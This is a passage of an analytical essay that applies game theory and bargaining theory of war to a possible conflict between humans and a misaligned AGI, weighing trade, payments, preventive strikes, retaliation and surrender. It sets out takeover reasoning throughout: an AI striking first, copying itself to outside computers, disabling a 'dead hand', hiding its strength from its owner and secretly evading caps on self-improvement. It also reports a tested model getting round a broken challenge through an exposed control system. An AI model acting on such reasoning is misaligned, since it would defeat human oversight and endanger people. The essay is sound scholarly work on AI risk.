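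Under moderate integration, no payment works. The AI needs more than 500, but paying that much would leave humans with less than 3000 at peace, so they would do better to strike. In general, a payment can remove both sides' greed only if their combined peace payoffs exceed their combined strike payoffs. The strike payoffs total 7000 in both cases, while the peace payoffs total 8000 for the later-stage laboratory and 7000 under moderate integration.

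Jackson and Morelli are more optimistic about payments. They find that unbiased leaders can always agree on a payment that prevents war if the agreement is binding. Their result differs because a surprise attack in their model is worth no more than any other war, whereas here it gives the attacker a large advantage that the payment has to outweigh. The calculation for the laboratory also assumes that payments continue only while both sides hold back, and that the AGI trusts the laboratory to keep making them.

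### Estimating the payoffs

Nobody measured the numbers in these tables, which *From Conflict to Coexistence* calls "stylized utility units". Modest changes to some of them would produce a different game. Under moderate integration, for example, lowering the AI strike payoff from 4000 to 3400 would produce a stag hunt. The tables help work out what follows from a given ranking, but they are not evidence about which ranking is correct.

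Some of the quantities behind the human ranking could be estimated now. Researchers could get some idea of the damage a shutdown would do by measuring customers' losses and recovery time when a company withdraws a model or an AI service fails. These estimates would probably be too low for an AGI, because customers can often switch to another supplier. Hospitals and grid operators could learn more by holding drills in which they work without AI for a day or a week. For the owner, the important figures are what the present model earns, how long a successor takes to train, and how often a new model has corrected the faults of the last one. A company would have most of these in its records. Economists could estimate how the benefits divide between the company and the public by comparing the company's revenue with what users would pay to keep the service.

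The chance that a shutdown fails is harder to estimate, because testing a model that does not resist gives little evidence about one that does. Developers could run shutdown drills with a model instructed to avoid being stopped. Engineers could also estimate how long a data centre would keep running without staff, which would help quantify the AI's strike payoff.

Drills cannot measure the losses from a war with an AGI, but the company and the public could still rank the outcomes differently over a wide range of guesses about those losses. In the invented example, the public loses 5,000 in a war and gains from a shutdown if the chance of failure is below about one in 500. If the loss were 500, that threshold would rise to one in 57, and the company would still accept a risk more than twelve times as high.

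## Testing whether the AI prefers war to peace

A greedy AI may still prefer peace to open war. Under the formulas that rebuild Salib and Goldstein's table, it prefers war, which makes the game a deadlock, when

q(1 − e) > s,

where q is its chance of winning, e the fraction of the stakes that war destroys, and s its share at peace.

This condition can hold for both strong and weak AIs. A very strong AI may lose almost nothing by going to war and need nothing from humans, so the left side is close to 1. A much weaker AI may get so little from peace that even a poor chance of winning a war is better.

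### An AI that gets little from peace

Suppose an AI would get 2% of the stakes in peace and has a 10% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. War is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of the stakes to the AI, four times as much as peace. The AI would prefer war if its chance of winning were above 0.02/0.8 = 2.5%. The table gives this break-even point for other peacetime shares, and for a war that destroys two thirds of everything, as in the published model.

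| AI's share at peace | Prefers war if its chance of winning is above (war destroys 20%) | Prefers war if its chance of winning is above (war destroys two thirds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.125% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 6% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 50% | 62.5% | Never |

The AI's share at peace affects the break-even point more than the war's destructiveness does. Making the war far more destructive multiplies the break-even point by 2.4, while cutting the AI's share from 50% to 2% divides it by 25.

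An AI that belongs to a company is near the top of this table, because its owner can take whatever it earns. If its share is exactly zero, the AI prefers war however small its chance of winning, provided the war leaves something to win. Salib and Goldstein expect legal penalties to have no effect on such an AI, because it already expects to lose everything. But its share may be slightly above zero, because an AI whose goals partly overlap with its owner's gets something from its ordinary work even if it owns nothing.

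Expecting to be replaced has the same effect as having a small share. An AI with a 20% share of the stakes and a 90% chance of losing that share before using it expects to get 2%, as in the example.

Trade makes peace the better choice for the AI only if the AI expects trade to last. In the contract model, humans and the AI each gain 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5000 it could get from a surprise strike. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But discounting also caps the total gain. For example, if there is a chance p after each exchange that trading ends for good, perhaps because humans repeal the law, the AI's expected total is 3/p. This beats the published war payoff of 1000 only if p is below 1 in 333, and it beats a surprise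 strike only if p is below 1 in 1,667. An AI that expects about 300 exchanges would gain only about 900 from them, so it would rather fight now.

The test does not fit an AI with a modest goal, which may do best with a small but secure share. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, doubts that the AIs people build will be so easily satisfied. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. He expects the most profitable AIs to be persistent, and gives an example from the testing of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a computer program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model found an exposed control system on the machine running the test, started a new copy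 of the program, and had it print the text. This is good evidence that training on hard problems makes a model persistent within a task, but much weaker evidence that a model will go on wanting resources once the task is done.

### An AI that loses almost nothing by fighting

Even a strong AI would lose something by going to war. Salib and Goldstein describe the conditions under which it could ignore those losses. The AI would need to be confident of beating humans with negligible risk to itself. It would also need weapons that are cheap to make, are deadly to people but leave the world's resources intact, and act too fast for humans to destroy those resources out of spite.

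Such an AI might still prefer peace if it could gain from trading with humans. Suppose trade increases the total stakes by a fraction g. The AI then prefers war only if

q(1 − e) > s(1 + g).

Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of winning a war that destroys 10% of the stakes, so war is worth 85.5% of the original stakes to it. If it has 80% of the stakes at peace and there is no trade, it prefers war. If trade increases the total by 10%, its 80% share is worth 88% of the original stakes, so it prefers peace, and humans get 22%. A strong AI's preference can therefore depend on whether humans have anything to trade.

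Humans could sell the AI resources that it values more than they do, but that trade ends once those resources have changed hands. Salib and Goldstein argue that peace then depends on the value of human labour. They expect humans to remain better than AIs at some tasks for longer than many people think, but they expect AIs to eventually become more efficient at everything.

At that point the argument relies on comparative advantage, the idea that trade depends on what each side gives up by doing a task itself. For example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice still hires her, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that wants to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers, even if its own robots would do the work better, so that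 it can put more of its resources into the search.

The analogy needs correcting because an AI can copy itself and is unlikely to run short of time. It is more likely to run short of chips or energy, and which of these is scarce matters a great deal to humans. Suppose a robot can do a technician's daily work using one hour on a chip and one kilowatt-hour of electricity. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. The table gives the value to the AI of the resources the robot and the human each use, if a unit of the scarce resource is worth 10 and a unit of the plentiful one is worth 0.1.

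| What the AI is short of | Cost of using the robot | Cost of feeding the technician |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10.1 | 0.24 |
| Energy | 10.1 | 24 |

If chips are scarce, the AI can pay the technician many times the cost of their food and still save. If energy is scarce, keeping the technician alive takes more energy than the work is worth, even before counting the energy used to grow and transport the food. Salib and Goldstein accept this result, writing that an energy-constrained AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They add that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and end its energy shortage, so greater power need not make humans useless. But humans would have to survive until the reactors were running.

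### The case that a superintelligence would not trade

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that life on Earth will end if AI companies succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argues that the theory of comparative advantage assumes both parties go on existing. After cars arrived, people sent horses to glue factories because the horses' work was no longer always worth the hay.

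A commenter on the LessWrong post *Comparative advantage and AI* points out the same gap. The theorem compares trading with being left alone, so it doesn't rule out that one side could do better still by killing the other and taking its possessions. Another LessWrong post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have some other protection, but gives no extra security to people who have none. Comparing this with trade between countries can mislead, because much of what an invader wants from another country is its people and infrastructure, which are slow to rebuild.

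These objections refute the claim that comparative advantage guarantees safety. They are weaker against Salib and Goldstein, who compare trade with war and admit that a strong enough AI would choose war. The remaining dispute is over how large the gains from trade would have to be. If the AI were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it would prefer peace only if trade brought it more than everything humans kept. An AI that got 80% of the total at peace would need trade to raise that total by more than 25%. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans could use a given amount of sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than it could produce itself.

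Valuable labour might not protect people's freedom either. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that a superintelligence that wanted human work "could probably force people to produce it". Salib and Goldstein say that conflict destroys the gains from trade by killing the workers, but an AI that won without killing them would keep much of those gains.

The two camps agree that if the first AIs humans consider for rights can reliably overpower humanity and have no need of it, then, as Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." They disagree about how capable an AI can become before it reaches that point. Salib and Goldstein think its abilities could far exceed human level and it would still have something to lose from war.

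### Whether another peace would beat war

Yudkowsky also argues that a superintelligence indifferent to humans would not spare Earth's sunlight. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output, but giving up even that much would leave the AI with slightly less for its own purposes. He compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. This is a good reply to people who think the size of the Solar System makes us safe, but it doesn't consider what the AI might give up to avoid a war. If the AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything in a war, its expected loss from that risk would be 0.1% of the stakes. If the stakes were the Sun's whole output, that would be about two million times the light that reaches Earth. An AI that could remove the risk by sparing the sunlight would gain by doing so.

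The political scientist James Fearon generalised this reasoning in the bargaining model of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) rejects the common assumption that rational states can be in a deadlock, with no agreement that both would prefer to war. Whatever result the two sides expect from fighting, they could both do better by agreeing to divide the stakes in the same proportions and share what the war would have destroyed.

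Salib and Goldstein describe a hypothetical war that destroys 20% of all resources and is worth 40% to each side. Both sides prefer peace if it gives the AI between 40% and 60%. The range of agreements that both sides prefer to war is as wide as the loss they avoid. In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both gain from any split that gives each more than $30. The range is $40 wide because the fight would cost $40 in total.

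The AI with 2% of the stakes seemed to be in a deadlock because war is worth 8% to it. War is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% to humans, so both sides would prefer peace to war if the AI got between 8% and 28% of the stakes.

| AI's share at peace | Humans' share at peace | AI prefers | Humans prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | War | Peace |
| 10% | 90% | Peace | Peace |
| 20% | 80% | Peace | Peace |
| 30% | 70% | War or peace: peace | War |

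A payoff table with two moves per side has only one peaceful outcome, and its payoffs are fixed before anyone chooses. A deadlock in the table may therefore show only that this peace is bad for the AI. If humans gave the AI 10%, they would keep 90%, which is 18 points more than they could expect from war.

But ending the deadlock would not be enough to secure peace. Suppose a surprise strike would give the same AI a 15% chance of success and destroy a tenth of the stakes. The strike would then be worth 13.5% of the stakes to the AI. A 10% share is better for it than war but worse than a surprise strike, so its preferences are those of a prisoner's dilemma. To remove its greed as well, humans would have to give it more than 13.5%, which is well within the range.

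A larger share might also make the AI stronger. If humans gave it 20% and it used those resources to raise its chance of winning from 10% to 30%, war would be worth 24% to it, and it would again prefer war. The settlement lasts only while its chance of winning stays below 25%. To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to buy weapons and political influence or to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and requiring them to keep records of how they use their computing power. They also suggest that humans invest in defence and in skills that complement the AI's, because the settlement depends on the balance of power between the two sides. Even so, as power shifts, either side may have reason to break its promises.

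Peace also requires both sides to have roughly similar expectations of a war. If war would destroy 20% of the resources, both can prefer an agreement only if their estimates of their own chances of victory add up to less than 125%. If humans correctly put their chance at 90%, the AI could put its own at almost 35%, rather than the true 10%, and some division would still seem better than war to both. Fearon argues that rational opponents with the same information would reach the same estimate, so a lasting difference must come from something one of them is hiding. A misaligned AI may well have something to hide, since its owner might retrain it after learning how well it could resist. Partly for this reason, Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs broad privacy rights.

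### Conflicts that no division settles

Fearon's argument rests on assumptions that seem reasonable for states but might fail for an AI. One is that neither side values the other's defeat for its own sake. An AI whose goal is directly opposed to human survival would gain something from victory that no share of the resources could give it. In the example, humans would give up at most 28% of the stakes to avoid a war. Because the AI has only a one-in-ten chance of winning, it would refuse this offer only if it valued eliminating humans at more than twice all the resources in dispute. A stronger AI, with a 95% chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of the stakes, would refuse every division humans would accept if it valued their elimination at only about 11% of the stakes. Most of the misaligned goals in these debates, such as finding prime numbers, involve no such hostility.

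Fearon also assumes that neither side prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average value. He thinks this is plausible for political leaders, because one who kept taking such gambles would eventually lose the state. But an AI could have a goal that makes such gambles sensible. Suppose it needs 30% of the stakes to achieve anything. Humans expect 72% from war, so they would give up at most 28%, which is worthless to the AI. War gives the AI a 10% chance of success, so no division is better than war for both sides.

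A goal like this turns divisible resources into an indivisible prize. Fearon accepts that disputes over indivisible things, such as which prince should take the Spanish throne, could logically cause war, but he doesn't find this explanation very convincing. The sides can usually add money or other concessions, take turns, or draw lots. He cites reports that Mafia bosses used lotteries to divide building contracts among families. Humans and the AI could also draw lots. If a draw gave the AI a 12% chance of getting 30% of the resources, it would do better than in a war, and humans would keep 96.4% on average.

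But if the AI lost the draw, it would have nothing useful left and would again prefer to fight. The loser would have no reason to accept the result. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same is true of war in general, and that indivisible stakes should therefore count as a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation for war. A human–AI conflict of this kind would be less a true deadlock than a case in which an acceptable peace exists but neither side can rely on it.

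Peace may also use up resources. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev, 2005) lists the costs of peace among four reasons why rational opponents might fight. If humans and the AI had to put a lot of resources into guarding against each other, there would be less to divide. In the example, war would destroy 20% of the stakes, so if these precautions used up more than that, no division would be better than war for both sides. For a war as destructive as the one in the published table, the precautions would have to use up more than two thirds of the stakes.

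### A peace that humans would find terrible

If an AI could win easily and with few losses, there would be very little to bargain over. The most that humans can get from any agreement is the AI's expected loss from fighting, 1 − q(1 − e), because the AI would rather fight than give up more. The least they would accept is what they expect to get from war.

| AI's chance of winning | Share of the stakes destroyed by war | Least humans would accept | Most the AI would give up |
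|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 72% | 92% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 10% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 2% | 1% | 3% |

In every row, some agreement beats war for both sides, so none of these cases has to be a deadlock. But in the last row, the best peace humans could get would leave them with 3% of what the two sides had between them. If everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, they would still take up about 5% of the world's land, and farming now uses about a third of all land. A 3% share would probably not support the present population, let alone lift billions out of poverty. Humans would still accept it, since they would expect only 1% from a war.

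The size of the Solar System would at first do little to make peace more attractive to an AI. To build on a vast scale in space, it would have to start with the energy, metals and factories on Earth, which people need to live. Leaving those to humans would slow its growth when delay might harm it most. If it were already established in space, Earth would matter much less to it, and it might offer humans better terms.

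Wages might not make up the difference. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to produce as much as possible. It doesn't ensure that the market wage will buy what people need. People could work for an AI, at peace with it, and earn too little to live on.

Humans could claim a larger share if they could make war worse for the AI. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system, which would automatically destroy resources the AI values if it took over. If such a system raised the destruction in the last row from 2% to 30%, the AI would give up as much as 31% to avoid a war. But the AI would have to believe that the system would work. An AI strong enough to win 99% of the time might be able to disable the system first, and it might run on so many computers that even the world's nuclear weapons could not destroy enough of them.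 Humans would also need many of the resources that the system would destroy.

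## Testing whether striking first pays

In the tables so far, each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. In a real conflict, one side may see what the other has done before it acts, and a victim may survive an attack and hit back. The balance of power may change while both sides wait. Any of these can change a side's best move even if its goals stay the same.

### When one side sees the other's move

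Game theorists solve sequential games by backward induction. They work out the last mover's best reply to each move the other side could make, then find the first mover's best move given those replies.

Suppose humans move first and the AI sees what they do. In the stag hunt, the AI's best reply is to copy them, so it holds back if they do and fights if they attack. Humans are therefore choosing between peace, worth 3 to them in the earlier table, and war, worth 1, so they hold back. War was also an equilibrium when both sides chose at once, but it isn't one here because the AI no longer has to guess.

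In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, the AI attacks no matter what humans do. If humans move first, they get 0 by holding back and 1000 by attacking, so they attack. The outcome is the same if the AI moves first, because both sides face the same payoffs.

The order of moves does matter when the two sides have different rankings.

| Humans' ranking | AI's ranking | Humans move first | AI moves first |
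|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Stag hunt | Peace | Peace |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | War | War |
| Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | War | Peace |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Peace | War |

Peace results whenever the side that moves second is not greedy. In the third row, a greedy AI that has to move first does not attack, because humans would fight back if attacked and would otherwise leave it alone. It could get the strike payoff only if humans had no chance to respond.

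So it matters a great deal whether a side can safely wait. Jervis argues that a state able to survive being exploited can in effect move second, since it doesn't have to attack just because others might. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe behind the sea and took a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent, while Austria, with strong neighbours on every side, claimed a right to interfere in other states before trouble could spread. Humans are in something like Britain's position as long as an AI runs only in its owner's data centre, because they could probably survive whatever it did first. The AI is worse off than Austria, since it couldn't strike back once deleted. At that stage, whether there is a fight depends mainly on whether the people who control the off switch are greedy.

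Holding back is also easy to reverse. Humans who leave an AI alone can still shut it down later, so the AI learns little from their restraint. Backward induction assumes that the first move can't be taken back, so for restraint to count as a first move, humans would have to give up some of their power to attack.

### The advantage of surprise

Jervis says the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He separates two questions. The first is whether a dollar spent on defence can offset a dollar spent on attack, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether a side does better, with the forces it already has, to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack, which affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

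His example is 1914. On land, each side believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an irreversible lead. At sea, everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal defences made attack unpromising, so the navies prepared to defend themselves. The armies were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender, but they believed that striking first gave an advantage, and that was enough to make waiting seem dangerous.

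Powell shows how large the first-strike advantage must be before no peaceful division can satisfy both sides. Suppose the sides are evenly matched and any war destroys 20% of the resources. Striking first raises a side's chance of winning above one half.

| Chance of winning when striking first | What a first strike is worth to each side | Shares that keep both from striking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
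| 55% | 44% | 44% to 56% |
| 60% | 48% | 48% to 52% |
| 62.5% | 50% | 50% only |
| 70% | 56% | None |

In the last row, the two sides' shares would have to add up to 112% of the resources for both to be content. A moderate advantage from striking first is therefore enough to produce greed on at least one side, however they divide the resources. How large the advantage must be depends on how much war destroys. If war destroyed half the resources or more, both sides would prefer some division to striking first, even if whoever struck first were certain to win.

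Jervis's other variable is whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Most dangerous: even peaceful states must behave like aggressors | Preparations cause alarm, but all sides can be fairly secure |
| Preparations look different | Peaceful states can show what they are, but aggression may still pay | Safest |

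Human–AI conflict could easily fall in the top row, where defensive measures are hard to tell apart from offensive ones. An AI that copies itself to outside computers protects itself against deletion and also gains a base for an attack. An off switch protects humans and is also the weapon the AI has most reason to fear. Neither side could easily prove that it wanted these things only for defence. It is much less certain that attackers would have the advantage, because nobody has fought such a war.

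### Retaliation

An attacker gains less from striking first if the victim keeps some means of retaliating. Humans might still be able to act without the systems the AI has disabled, and an AI might have copies or allies that its attackers could not reach. In nuclear deterrence, each state expects the other to have enough weapons left after any attack to devastate the attacker. Jervis describes this as a situation in which neither side can protect itself, and it can be stable because neither gains by striking first.

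Suppose the victim of a successful strike in the published table has an 80% chance of retaliating, and retaliation destroys 60% of what the attacker would otherwise have. The attacker expects to lose 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of its payoff, so the payoff from striking falls from 5000 to 2600, less than the 3000 from peace. If both sides can retaliate like this, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The same change happens whenever the expected loss from retaliation is above 40%.

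If only humans can retaliate, the AI no longer gains by attacking peaceful humans, but humans still gain by attacking a peaceful AI. War is then still the only equilibrium when both sides choose at once, because the AI expects an attack. American defence analysts recognised a similar problem around 1960. Jervis reports that some thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because it would have less reason to strike first if it could survive a first strike. The drawback, Jervis adds, is that the other side may rely on its new protection while it does harm.

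Humans would therefore want the AI's protection to be what Jervis calls "mostly passive", making the AI harder to destroy but no more dangerous. Preserved model weights come close to this, since a stored file cannot attack anyone. But they reduce only the AI's fear, and would not deter a greedy owner, who loses nothing by leaving the file where it is.

Backward induction also raises a doubt about retaliation. Once a strike has succeeded, the victim may have nothing to gain by hitting back, and an attacker who expects this will not take the threat seriously. The threat works if the victim values punishment for its own sake or has arranged in advance for retaliation to follow automatically, though a false alarm could set off automatic retaliation. If retaliation made war worse than submission for both sides, the game would become chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that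 it will never back down.

### Attacking before the other side grows stronger

An attack made out of fear can be preemptive or preventive. The attacker strikes preemptively if it believes the other side is about to attack, and preventively if it believes the other side will be stronger later, even if that side has no hostile plans today. Proof of peaceful intentions can stop a preemptive attack but may not stop a preventive one, because intentions can change once power has shifted.

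Political scientists call one version of this problem the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. Goldstein gives a modern example, Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

In the earlier example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and humans would win with probability 0.9. Fighting it today is worth 72% of the resources to them. If they waited until the AI had improved, their chance of winning would fall to 0.5. The AI could then expect 40% from a war, so it would refuse any deal that gave it less. Humans could keep at most 60%, so they do better to strike now and expect 72%.

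The AI would badly want to avoid a war today, since it expects to get only 8% from one. It would gladly promise to accept 15% for ever, which would leave humans with 85% and make both sides better off than in a war. But humans know that once the AI could get 40% by fighting, it would have no reason to settle for 15%. The promise is useless unless something binds the AI to it. Powell calls this a commitment problem, and it can cause war even if both sides agree on all the numbers.

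His general result for patient opponents is that war follows if the rise in one side's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of resources that survives a war, is larger than the fraction that war destroys. In the example, the chance of winning rises from 10% to 50% and war destroys 20% of the resources, so 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which exceeds 0.2. At that level of destruction, any rise of more than 25 percentage points would be enough. If war destroyed more than about 29% of the resources, the same rise would no longer justify a preventive attack.

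The speed of the change also matters, because humans can take most of the resources while the AI is still weak. Suppose humans value each year's resources 5% less than the previous year's, and the AI's chance of winning rises at a steady rate. At best, humans get everything until the rise is complete and 60% from then on.

| Years the AI takes to rise from 10% to 50% | Most humans can get by waiting | War today |
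|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 72% |
| 3 | 66% | 72% |
| 7 | Just over 72% | 72% |
| 10 | 76% | 72% |

Slow growth can therefore remove the preventive motive. The more patient humans are, the slower the rise would have to be, and if they discounted the future by only 1% a year, it would have to take about 36 years. A sudden jump is worse than steady growth, even if it is far away, because humans would have reason to strike just before it.

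The first-strike advantage works the same way. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that holding back lets the opponent strike first, which amounts to a large, rapid shift of power. This is why Powell treats preemptive and preventive war as forms of a single problem.

### Which side would attack

Humans are the attackers in this example because an AI that expects to grow stronger has good reason to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that the standard models, including Powell's, predict that rising states will not go to war. They also give Germany and Japan as counterexamples, since both were weak but rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

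A rising AI might attack anyway if it expected humans to act on their preventive motive. It would be preempting a preventive attack, and humans who understood this would have even less reason to wait. This could happen even if neither side were greedy in the sense used so far. Both might prefer to leave things as they are permanently if they could rely on today's balance of power not changing.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an objection by Debs and Monteiro. If a state's military investments are fully visible, the state never starts a build-up because it knows that doing so would provoke an attack. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about whether power is about to shift. An AI that could improve itself only in plain view would have a similar reason to refrain, but one that could do so secretly would create the uncertainty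 that Debs and Monteiro think leads to war.

The objection does not account for the fact that AI companies train the systems that may later threaten them, whereas Sparta could not decide how fast Athens grew. Humans could remove much of the preventive motive by not making the AI stronger, which would be far less destructive than a war. But a company that stopped would still face competitors that did not, so humans may be unable to commit to one another to stop.

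### Goldstein's case that war is likely

Goldstein's article, published in *AI and Society* in July 2025, is about AIs with strategic reasoning, roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with humans' goals. He thinks an AI government would make a war with humans easier to fight but isn't necessary, because AIs inside existing countries could fight a civil war, perhaps as loosely coordinated guerrillas. He argues that three causes of war would be unusually strong.

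**Judging strength.** Goldstein gives seven reasons why an AI's strength would be hard to judge:

- A score on a benchmark test does not translate into a chance of winning a war.
- The fighting might be mostly digital, over information or control of the internet, and there is little experience of such wars.
- Weapons would affect the two sides differently. Biological weapons, for example, might do nothing to an AI.
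- Humans and AIs have no past wars to learn from.
- Researchers have little insight into how AI systems reach their goals.
- AI systems can behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in which developers tested them.
- AIs might make decisions in nanoseconds, and it is hard to predict how that would affect the result.

Both sides could find the outcome of a war hard to predict and still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore adds that humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently, that either side may bluff, and that people who think of AIs as tools may not take the possibility of defeat seriously. Suppose humans are certain they would win a war that would destroy 20% of the resources. They expect 80% from fighting, so they will offer the AI at most 20%. An AI that correctly puts its chance of winning at one half expects 40% from fighting, so it will refuse. They can reach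 a deal only if the AI thinks its chance is below 25%.

Goldstein expects AI power to grow in ways that make bargains hard to keep. Scaling laws, the regular improvements in prediction that come from training models with more data and computing power, give companies a reason to keep investing. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AIs may also speed up the improvement of their successors. A jump in a test score is only weak evidence of a jump in the chance of winning a war, but one large enough jump in AI power would suffice for Goldstein's argument.

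Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off switch would become weaker, and humans who allowed an AI to improve itself would make it stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even limited improvement shifts some power. Powell's analysis suggests that this is too pessimistic. In a model by Fearon that he discusses, one side keeps giving up territory that makes its opponent stronger. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, the two sides never fight. War becomes certain only if a single concession shifts the balance sharply, by at least 25 percentage points if war would destroy 20% of the resources. By this standard, letting an AI make small, well-monitored improvements to itself might be negotiable, but giving up the only working off switch probably would not be.

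The two sides might also fail to keep a war limited. Goldstein models this as a stag hunt in which each side chooses between limited and total war.

| | AI fights a limited war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Humans fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides prefer a limited war, but each would choose total war if it expected the other to. Human opponents have often solved this problem with focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for solutions that stand out to everyone without discussion. For example, they might stop fighting at a coastline or use only conventional weapons. Such limits work best when they are symmetrical, because each army spares the other's cities partly to protect its own.

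An AI might have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs. Without recognisable equivalents, even tit for tat (answering each move in kind) becomes hard to define. The AI's data centres might stand inside human cities, so attacking it would kill people. Distance usually weakens an attacker but might offer little protection against an opponent that runs on computer networks.

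This part of the argument is in tension with Salib and Goldstein's model, where a limited attack is a mistake because the victim can regroup. In the table above, a limited war is best for both sides if each trusts the other to limit itself. The two models are consistent only if the lack of focal points makes that trust impossible. That is a claim about coordination, and it might no longer hold if the sides could talk.

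### What Goldstein would do about it

To reduce misjudgment, Goldstein recommends better tests of militarily relevant abilities, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. He also wants AIs to analyse evidence in ways that resemble human reasoning. These measures would help if the two sides disagreed about who would win, but they would not solve a commitment problem, and might make it more urgent by showing humans how quickly their advantage was disappearing. Powell describes something similar in the 1930s, when Britain moved closer to war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted.

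To deal with shifting power, he proposes limiting the growth of AI capabilities and ruling out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. This directly addresses the cause of preventive war. If a cap kept the AI's chance of winning at 30% in the earlier example, humans could keep up to 76% in a later deal, more than the 72% they expect from a war today. But the cap would have to be believable, and an AI that wanted to improve itself would have reason to evade it.

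To create focal points, Goldstein suggests clearly separating military from civilian AIs, or giving AIs physical bodies so that both sides have something similar to lose. He also considers the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of announcing a "price list" in advance, in which each human city, for example, might correspond to a particular cluster of computers. Another of his suggestions is to create a physical state for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica, so that any war could centre on its borders. That could make a conflict easier to contain, but it would also give the AIs a secure base, and handing it over might shift a lot of power to them.

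Other proposals aim to make war less attractive or harder to organise. Trade and property rights would raise the value of peace. Building AIs with many different designs might make it harder for them to act together, and giving them rights within existing countries might attach them to those countries instead of to each other. Goldstein also hopes that AIs could take part in democratic institutions, since democracies rarely fight one another. That pattern comes entirely from human societies, so it is limited evidence about AIs.

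The proposals conflict with one another. An AI state would help AIs act together, while a variety of designs is meant to prevent that. Making AIs think like humans also conflicts with making them think very differently from one another. Goldstein offers these as possible interventions to explore, and they would need to be prioritized according to which cause of war seems most pressing.

### A period of mutual vulnerability

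Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have concentrated on an AGI that carries out its objective in a way its makers did not expect, and have neglected the possibility that it might come to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. Totschnig describes a situation in which humans and an AGI are each vulnerable to the other, which could lead to all-out war. Trying to control the AGI might then cause the catastrophe that control is supposed to prevent.

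*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) gives a fuller account of Totschnig's model. As they describe it, even a short period of vulnerability could push two well-disposed sides into war. Totschnig models this situation as a stag hunt and recommends that humans surrender before the AGI has to choose. He thinks surrender is their best option if the probability that the AGI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold.

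Surrender is the visible, hard-to-reverse first move that backward induction calls for. If the AGI has a stag hunt ranking, it then has nothing left to fear and no reason to attack, so humans get peace. If it has a prisoner's dilemma ranking, surrender leaves humans with the victim payoff instead of the war payoff. Advice to surrender is therefore sensible under the first ranking but disastrous under the second. A 2023 conference abstract by Totschnig lists "prisoner's dilemma" among its keywords, but his recommendation depends on the AGI being likely to have the stag hunt ranking.

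Mossakowski and Grass find this too pessimistic. They object that a game in which each side moves once, and can only attack or surrender, leaves out the many ways humans could show they are willing to cooperate. They propose starting with strong guidance and gradually negotiating more authority for an AI over its own decisions as it shows that it can cooperate. Early failures would then happen while the AI was still weak and humans could recover.

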